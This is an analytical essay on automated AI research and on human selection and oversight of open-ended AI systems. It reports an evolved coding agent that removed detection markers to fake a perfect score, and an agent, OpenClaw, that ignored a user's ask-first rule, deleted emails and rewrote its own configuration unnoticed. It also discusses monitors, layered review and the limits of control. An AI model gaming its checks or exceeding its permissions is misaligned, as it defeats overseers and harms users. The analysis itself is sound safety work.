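The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and its collaborators, automates almost all of the research process. In the first version, people gave it a topic and some working code. A language model then proposed ideas and scored them for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system could pursue an idea without human approval. It ran the experiments, wrote the paper and reviewed it using a machine-learning conference's guidelines. *The AI Scientist* (2024) puts the cost at about $15 a paper.

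A later version of Sakana's system worked without the starting code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that three of the system's papers entered blind review at a 2025 workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana's team had picked the three from a larger set, so human selection contributed to that result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that papers are so cheap to generate that a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances.

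Google's Co-Scientist leaves more to its users. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a scientist specifies the research goal and can add preferences and constraints. AI agents then propose hypotheses, and a tournament ranks them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that researchers tested some of the system's suggested leukaemia drugs on cells in the laboratory. The paper also warns that people can mistake a suggestion worth testing for a broader discovery. Scientists decide which hypotheses deserve an experiment, although the tournament determines which ones they see first.

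The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves programs that write code. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. In each round, the system picks parent agents from an archive and has them modify their own code. It then tests the offspring on programming tasks and discards those that no longer work. If a is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is its number of working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

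1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine offspring gets a selection weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20% of the tasks and has no offspring gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it. This gives weak agents a chance to become stepping stones, even though no person has judged them promising. The researchers wrote the selection rule, and the system can't change it.

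The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive let them trace where each change came from. They still found an agent gaming its score. They had asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, and used markers in the agents' logs to detect these claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Later systems change who or what chooses. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by how productive an agent's whole lineage is. This is closer to measuring an agent's value as a stepping stone. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which moves another decision from the designers to the machine.

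| | Sets the question | Proposes ideas | Picks which to pursue | Checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | People, by choosing a topic | Language model | Language model | Language model, and sometimes outside reviewers |
| Co-Scientist | The scientist using it | AI agents | A tournament, then the scientist | Laboratory experiments |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers, by choosing the tests | The agents | A fixed formula | Test scores |

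### What the laboratories report about themselves

Companies that build leading AI models also use them in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

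OpenAI cites its own measurements to support this. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

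The share of their text that agents devote to planning is also a poor measure of their influence. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code would have taken thousands of lines. A researcher may pick one of five directions, but the agent that suggested them decided what the options were.

Anthropic says that its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the term, which comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI would also identify the problem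 and decide what work was needed only at AL5, and Anthropic places none of its measured work at that level.

Claude therefore "leads" much as a builder leads work on a house somebody else ordered. The 26% is self-reported too. Anthropic based it on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the rating. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 3.1 workdays, which measure how long agents run, not how much responsibility they have.

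### Checking falls behind

AI output is growing faster than the number of people who can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies 802 developers at a company with a "2x" productivity mandate. AI came to write about 90% of the proposed code changes. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

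For every 100 changes at the start, there were later 310. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The company coped partly by using AI review and automatic approval.

Public code shows a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically lower for changes with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50%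 in early 2024, before tools that write code on their own came into use, and it later fell below 30%.

Code review mainly controls what a project accepts, but it also affects direction when later work builds on code that nobody has read.

Anthropic monitors its agents mostly with automated systems. Mint reports that one system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they wouldn't flag an agent that spent a week on a worthless experiment.

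On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant enough. People therefore chose the problems and decided which results to publish, while the model found the arguments.

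The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Lean can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the result is new or worth having.

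News outlets disagree about what experts have confirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but also that mathematicians still need to assess the results. International Business Times Australia says the group has not endorsed them. In mid-October, the best-known claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, still lacked independent confirmation.

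The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If a specialist needed a week to check each family of results, all 372 would take more than seven years of one person's work. No single person could check them all, because the results cover so many fields. Mathematicians could share the work, but they would have to put aside problems they had chosen themselves. A large release can therefore influence the direction of a field before anyone has accepted its results.

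### Two papers rejected by the people who asked the question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

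The authors rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled the authors' own. But the agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided the ideas were wrong and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

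The agents also received plenty of criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds and never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So a lack of ideas or criticism was less of a problem than the agents' failure to recognise when an approach was no longer worth pursuing.

This evidence comes from only two papers. The authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, so the findings are less likely to be a quirk of one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

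### Will research taste stay human?

People in AI companies often call the missing skill "taste". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as the judgment to pick important problems, tell which results are reliable and recognise when an approach will lead nowhere. It calls taste a human advantage "for now" and suggests that models may acquire it, just as they learned to explain why jokes are funny.

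The main evidence comes from 129 moments in real research sessions when an Anthropic researcher took a detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 won 64%.

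Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a different suggestion had a good chance of being better. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, models won only about 20% of the time. If these rates hold generally and a share q of moments are weak ones, a model beats the researcher on more than half of all moments only if

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5, or q > 0.68.

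Letting the model decide every step would make sense only if researchers were going astray at least about two thirds of the time. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, especially if researchers can tell when they are going astray. The rise from 51% to 64% is also evidence of improvement, because every model was tested on the same moments.

Anthropic also argues that taste may matter less than researchers like to think, because great new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In one project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

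However, people had chosen that problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. An agent that can measure its progress can manage with poor taste, because it can use the score to decide which attempts to drop. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score. Together, the two results suggest that agents do well once somebody has turned a vague question into a measurable one.

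It is harder to predict whether models can also learn to choose research directions. Training needs some signal of which choices were good, and a research direction may take years to produce results. Experts' early ratings can serve as a substitute, but experts can miss the value of unfamiliar work. Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce this kind of judgment.

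"Taste" can mean skill at predicting which approach will work, or judgment about which results are worth having. Models could surpass people at prediction, as they have at Go. Judgment is needed for choices such as whether to spend a year making models faster or making them easier to understand. A model can learn to predict what people would decide, but better predictions would not settle who should decide.

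### What does a firm lose by waiting for people?

Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers the company's October study of its own workforce. An agent that never waited could do up to five times as much in the same session. But much of that extra work might be useless, because some of the skipped input would have been corrections.

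As the rest of a research project gets faster, waiting for people to choose its direction takes up a larger share of the total time. Anthropic relates this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. If people spend ten days of a 100-day project choosing what to do, and AI speeds up only the other 90, the project will still take at least ten days.

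| Speed-up of the other work | Days with human choice | Days without it | How many times faster without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 | 45 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 19 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12 |

If time is all that matters, the last column also shows how good the human choices must be to justify the wait. At a tenfold speed-up, they must make a project more than 2.1 times as likely to be worthwhile, and at a hundredfold speed-up, about 12 times as likely. People can shorten the wait by choosing the next project while the current one is still running.

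When experiments are expensive, having people choose the projects can save money even if it takes longer. Suppose each project needs $1 million of computing, and human choice raises the share of worthwhile projects from 10% to 20%. A firm then spends $5 million per worthwhile project instead of $10 million. If its computing power is limited, it has good reason to wait for people to choose. If each paper costs only $15 to produce, it may be cheaper to try everything and sort the results afterwards.

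But sorting also costs money. If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs two hours to read a $15 paper, the reading costs eight times as much as the paper. A firm that does its own reading therefore has a reason to filter ideas early. A firm that publishes everything passes much of the cost to outside experts, so it can profit from filtering less even if research as a whole suffers.

Waiting doesn't have to leave computers idle. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for safety reasons, and the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. OpenAI reports that work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. A firm waiting for a decision about one research direction can probably switch its computers to other work too, although that work may be less valuable.

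Firms also seem able to speed up AI development considerably without giving up human choice. The evaluation group METR worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR considered most useful out of the published report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

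Competition could still push firms further than they want to go. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. Similarly, a firm may think its researchers pick better directions than its models do, but still let the models pick if a rival gains by letting its own models pick. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports having done this. The pressure has already affected human review, since the company in the code study began bypassing its reviewers when they could not keep up.

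## What safety role do open-endedness researchers give to human selection and review?

A firm that lets AI models choose its research directions to save time may also be giving up a safeguard. Several researchers who design open-ended systems have warned that these systems could be dangerous and want people to keep selecting artifacts, checking them, or both. Four of their papers, published between 2019 and 2026, discuss the dangers and what people could do about them. None reports an experiment in which human selection or review made an open-ended system safer.

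### A process meant to run away

Jeff Clune, who helped build Endless Forms, both argues for open-ended systems and discusses their danger in *AI-GAs* (2019). He proposes AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the structure of a neural network, the way it learns and the environments it trains in, all of which researchers usually design by hand. He models them on biological evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence.

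Clune's main ethical concern about this approach is that it is "by definition, attempting to create a runaway process" leading to intelligence superior to our own. The change could also be sudden, because adding the last missing component might start an open-ended process in a system that had done little of interest before, even without more computing power. Clune thinks this is unlikely soon and expects warning signs, but he finds it far more conceivable here than in ordinary AI research that a scientist could start an experiment, go to sleep and wake up to find it had created sentient life. Human review would then come too late, unless the system had paused for it.

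### What designers hope for and what agents pursue

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things to explain how an open-ended search can depart from its designers' wishes. They use biological evolution as an example, supposing for the sake of argument that someone designed it to produce beneficial intelligence.

| | Meaning | In biological evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designers hope to get, without causing harm | Beneficial general intelligence |
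| Explicit incentives | What the search actually rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Food, sex and other things people want |

Even in ordinary AI training, the reward can fail to capture what the designers want. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. But someone who wants an accurate classifier can at least reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designers have to guess which conditions will eventually lead to something good, so Ecoffet and colleagues compare them to the regulators of an economy.

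Agents can then develop incentives that differ from the explicit ones. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that obesity and drug addiction now kill more people in rich countries than starvation does. They also see a benefit in this, since people value justice, love and creativity for their own sake and would have lost much of that if they had cared only about having as many children as possible. Designers might therefore want agents that outgrow the incentives that produced them. But nothing guarantees that such agents would care about people, and Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how likely they are to do so.

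They suggest four jobs for people, each of which acts at a different point:

- People could select the parents, so that human judgment becomes part of the explicit incentives.
- They could change the incentives during a run, after seeing what the old ones produce.
- They could stop an agent that is about to cause harm.
- They could breed the finished agents further to change what those agents pursue, as the Siberian team did with its foxes.

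Ecoffet and colleagues warn that interactive search can be "intractably expensive" even if it is safer, and they call for research into which kinds of human input have the most influence. Woolley and Stanley had shown that a few human choices could make novelty search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether combining human choices with novelty search could also make what it produces safer, but they don't test this, and they say they have few confident recommendations.

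One experiment they suggest is to run a search for a while, copy it and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies produced similar things, reviewers could learn from one run what to expect from another, but if the copies diverged widely, reviewers who approved one run would still know little about the rest.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose another experiment to test whether a search can avoid dangerous discoveries altogether. It would use Innovation Engines, the system that evolved a picture for each of many categories. Researchers would give the search a list of categories to fill, such as starfish, and a list to avoid, such as guns. The search would have to produce good pictures of starfish without ever producing a good picture of a gun, just by choosing which pictures to breed from. Failures would be harmless because the search only makes pictures. But the researchers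 would have to list the bad categories in advance, and the worst product of an open-ended search may belong to a category nobody has thought of.

### Understanding in both directions

Hughes and colleagues treat people and AI as one system that accumulates knowledge. People and AI each build on their own earlier findings, but people also have to understand AI's discoveries, and AI has to understand human knowledge. Hughes and colleagues see each of these exchanges as a place to add safety methods. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together because the right methods may depend on the system's design.

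People can understand an open-ended system without being able to guide it. Engineers can redirect an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent by changing its reward, but an open-ended system often has no fixed goal to change. Hughes and colleagues mention Picbreeder as one way for people to drive such a system, but say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended search effectively while keeping it open-ended. They add that guidance would make these systems more useful as well as safer, since an unguided search through all of mathematics might end up producing obscure theorems.

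Even if every part of this joint system is safe, the parts may interact badly. Hughes and colleagues therefore want systems that get better at handling new dangers as they appear, supported by monitoring and rapid responses. This approach works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from, so it would offer little protection against the kind of overnight jump that Clune describes.

### Why an approval lapses

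Sheth and colleagues express the limits of safety approval in a formula. Let h(A) be the harm an artifact A would do and Mₜ what reviewers know at time t. The estimated risk is the average harm they expect, given that knowledge:

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

They count an artifact as acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε. An approval lapses if, for some later times t′ < t*,

Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε.

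Suppose a system designs cleaning products. Its reviewers have studied the first 100 and accept at most one expected injury per million users. They approve product 101, a variation on a familiar product with 0.4 expected injuries per million. Product 500 mixes ingredients in a way nobody has tried and has 6 expected injuries per million. If the firm treated the approval of product 101 as approval of the system, it would sell product 500 too.

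The formula leaves out the hardest case. Both estimates use what the reviewers know at time t, so they would already reject product 500 if someone described it to them. It would be worse if they expected no harm from it and found out only later that they were wrong:

Rₜ(Aₜ*) ≤ ε but Rₜ*(Aₜ*) > ε.

The unpredictability that Sheth and colleagues describe makes this possible, but their formula doesn't cover it.

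Their condition also applies to systems that aren't open-ended, such as a factory that makes one safe ladder and one unsafe one. Open-endedness makes the problem worse because later artifacts increasingly differ from the ones people have checked. Still, an artifact can be hard to predict without being harmful, so a system could keep writing stranger poems and never cross the threshold.

Even if dangerous artifacts are rare, a search that makes many artifacts may well produce one. If each artifact independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being too dangerous, a search that makes a thousand has a 63% chance of producing at least one that is (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

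Sheth and colleagues illustrate the problem with reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts. One user told it to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, it discarded that instruction and began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another case, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These are good examples of permission outlasting the conditions under which someone gave it. They are weaker evidence about open-ended search, since in the first case the agent forgot a rule rather than discovering something new.

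### Interesting is not the same as safe

Someone choosing parent artifacts judges which are worth exploring, while a safety reviewer judges what harm they could do. A new way to make a virus more contagious could fascinate biologists but also kill many people. A slightly better wall paint is safe, but few researchers would want to explore it further. Clune warns of a runaway process in the same paper where he writes that creating alien forms of intelligence would be fascinating.

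Selecting for interest can even increase danger, because powerful artifacts may well be both more interesting and more dangerous. Breeders see the same kind of correlated response. In the earlier breeding example, a covariance of −20 lowered the second trait by 2 points. If interest and danger instead had a covariance of +20, each round of selection for interest would raise danger by 2 points.

Overlooking an artifact can do more harm in safety review than in selection. Someone choosing pictures to breed from can miss nine good ones out of ten and still have one to use, but a reviewer who misses one dangerous artifact in ten may have allowed a disaster. Selection also usually involves comparing artifacts with each other, and the best of 15 may be as dangerous as the other 14.

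People can make the search safer by refusing to breed from dangerous artifacts, but they have to look for danger as well as interest. Combining the two in one score is risky, because high interest could outweigh a serious hazard. It seems better to let reviewers veto what the search may build on and have other people choose among the rest.

### How well would the remedies work?

Sheth and colleagues describe their remedies as research directions, not complete solutions. The simplest is to have people filter which artifacts pass to the next round. A rejected artifact has no descendants, so one rejection can prevent many later problems. Picbreeder shows that people can steer a search in this way, but its pictures were harmless, so it doesn't show that they can steer one away from danger. The weakest assumption behind filtering is that people can recognise a dangerous line from its early members.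 Nobody foresaw that Picbreeder's alien face would lead to a car, and a harmless molecule could lead to a poison just as unexpectedly.

Layered review reduces the number of cases people have to check. Automatic monitors that are cheap to run screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable or expensive reviewers. Anthropic already monitors its agents in roughly this way. Suppose 100 of a million artifacts are dangerous, and the monitor flags 95 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. People then have to check about 1,100 artifacts instead of a million. If they catch 80% of the dangerous ones they see, they stop 76. The other 24 get through, 5 because the monitor missed them and 19 because people approved them.

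These figures depend on the monitor detecting dangers that may be new to it. If it flagged half the artifacts with a new kind of danger, people would stop only 40 out of 100 such artifacts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that AI review can't replace human understanding unless someone proves that the review is adequate. The paper supports a 2024 international statement that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly agree and take part.

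A complexity budget limits how far, or how fast, each artifact may depart from the one before it. This should help reviewers, because a small change to something familiar is easier to understand than a new design. Sheth and colleagues cite no test of the idea. Small steps also add up, so a limit of 2% more complexity per step would still allow an artifact to become seven times as complex after 100 steps. The idea's weakest assumption is that small changes have small effects. Deleting one line of a program can remove its safety check, and changing a single weight in the network that draws Picbreeder's skull made the skull open its mouth.

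A stricter version would limit how far an artifact can be from anything known to be safe, an idea borrowed from research on how robots can explore without harming themselves. This prevents gradual drift, but it also stops the search once it has explored the whole permitted region. To continue, people would have to approve artifacts near the edge and extend the region from there. The search could then go only as fast as people can review artifacts, and the delay may be justified in biology but not in art.

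The most ambitious remedy is an overseer that evolves with the system and learns to assess new kinds of artifact as they appear. *Hyperagents* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that automatic judges can improve. It describes a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose agents can also rewrite the way they modify themselves. Agents that had practised improving on other tasks learned to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Their score started at zero, which the paper attributes to the switch to a very different kind of task, but after 50 rounds their grades matched those of human experts 63% of the time.

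Experts had already graded those solutions, so the system could measure whether an agent was improving. Nobody has expert grades for dangers that don't exist yet. An evolving overseer could become more lenient instead of more perceptive, and people would have to keep supplying new judgments to detect that. Training on past failures can also make a judge too strict, as happened with the retrained image classifier that rejected good Picbreeder pictures.

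### Do reviewers have the knowledge, time and power they need?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. Reviewers need relevant information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also have to be able to act, and the action has to be feasible at the time. The table applies these conditions to a Picbreeder user and to a chemist reviewing a molecule from an automated search.

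| | Picbreeder user | Chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information available? | Yes, the whole picture is on the screen | Only if someone has run the right tests |
| Can they notice what matters? | At a glance | Only if the warning stands out among many results |
| Can they interpret it? | Yes, their own taste is the standard | Perhaps not, if the chemistry is new |
| Are they able to act? | Yes, they choose the parents | Only with authority over the search and the release |
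| Is the action feasible? | Yes, they can go back a generation | Not if others already have the recipe |

Picbreeder is therefore a poor guide to how well people could oversee a dangerous search. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the framework helps people find gaps in a plan, but not that filling them makes oversight effective.

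Reviewers often lack time even for familiar work. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one but found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical errors or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops collected people's experiences and did not measure how many errors each approach would find. The experts also had a sample solution, which a reviewer of new discoveries would not have.

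Long periods of watching also weaken oversight, because people are bad at staying alert when little happens. Gaube and colleagues add that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight and training then reinforces the poor oversight. For example, an agent might learn from careless approvals that careless work is acceptable.

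*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Reducing approvals makes sense for an agent that keeps doing similar work. But in an open-ended system, a good record comes from earlier artifacts, and approval of those artifacts can lapse. Reviewers could restore the stricter rules whenever the system starts doing unfamiliar work, but they would need a reliable way to tell when it has.

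Reviewers also need the power to stop what they find. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, particularly after an irreversible action. OpenClaw's user knew the agent was deleting emails but could not stop it. Reviewers of an open-ended search also need control over the archive, because a copy of a stopped agent there could still be used as a parent for new agents.

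*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires reviewers to have control over the outcome, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Exhaustion can take away their control over their own actions. A reviewer whose bonus depends on quick approvals may not intend to do the job properly, however much they know. Gaube and colleagues warn that if an organisation gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, it has an illusion of control and someone to blame when things go wrong.

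### Must safety, speed and novelty conflict?

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces a three-way trade-off between safety, how fast it makes artifacts and how novel those artifacts are. They write in a caption that a system can't maximise all three at once, but make the stronger claim in the text that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". The weaker claim is plausible, but neither has a proof.

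A fixed amount of review time would produce a trade-off among speed, novelty and safety. Suppose a system makes 40 artifacts a day, each takes 2 hours to check, and reviewers have 80 hours a day in total, so they can check everything. If the system doubles its speed and its artifacts become so novel that each takes 4 hours to check, reviewers can check only a quarter of them. But if a better testing tool cuts the time to 1 hour, they can check all 80. The system is then faster and its artifacts are more novel, but people still check all of them. If those checks are as good as the old ones, safety need not get worse.

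Sheth and colleagues' evidence is the growth of OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This fits the idea that a system can grow faster than it is secured, but it doesn't test the trade-off, because there is no slower or less inventive library for comparison, and the number of users measures popularity rather than novelty. A small, slow project with careless programmers could have as many vulnerabilities per skill.

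The trade-off also depends on what the system makes. Picbreeder could have produced pictures a thousand times faster without becoming dangerous. Sheth and colleagues therefore accept weaker guarantees in art and games than in drug discovery. They want designers to disclose how they balance the three aims, which is good advice even if the conflict is avoidable.

### Could open-ended systems do without such controls?

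Sheth and colleagues question some researchers' hope that groups of AI agents will develop cooperative behaviour without anyone imposing it. They argue that agents which cooperate in a controlled setting may not do so over long periods or with fewer restrictions. Cooperation can also be harmful if agents work together on something people would want to prevent.

Others point out that open-ended search can improve safety, for instance by generating many different attacks on a model so that engineers can fix its weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues accept this but say the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. The use matters here too, because a search for attacks on a test copy of a model is much easier to contain than one that acts on people's accounts.

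The most serious objection is that open-ended systems may be too hard to constrain, so safety measures would either fail or remove what makes the systems valuable. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly and that early analysis can prevent both accidents and excessive regulation later. Their reply addresses the worry about excessive caution, but not the possibility that the measures won't work. If the measures don't work, the remaining choices are to keep such systems away from anything they could seriously harm, or not to run them.

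*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 2026 agenda by Lu et al. to automate AI research fully, without human inspection, although Lu et al. acknowledge that its safety is an open problem. Sheth and colleagues want safety to come before deployment, while Hughes and colleagues want researchers to develop safety alongside open-endedness. A team could do both by studying safety as it builds a system and keeping the system isolated until its safeguards pass independent tests. Clune's sleeping scientist had not deployed anything, so isolation would have to begin with the first experiments.
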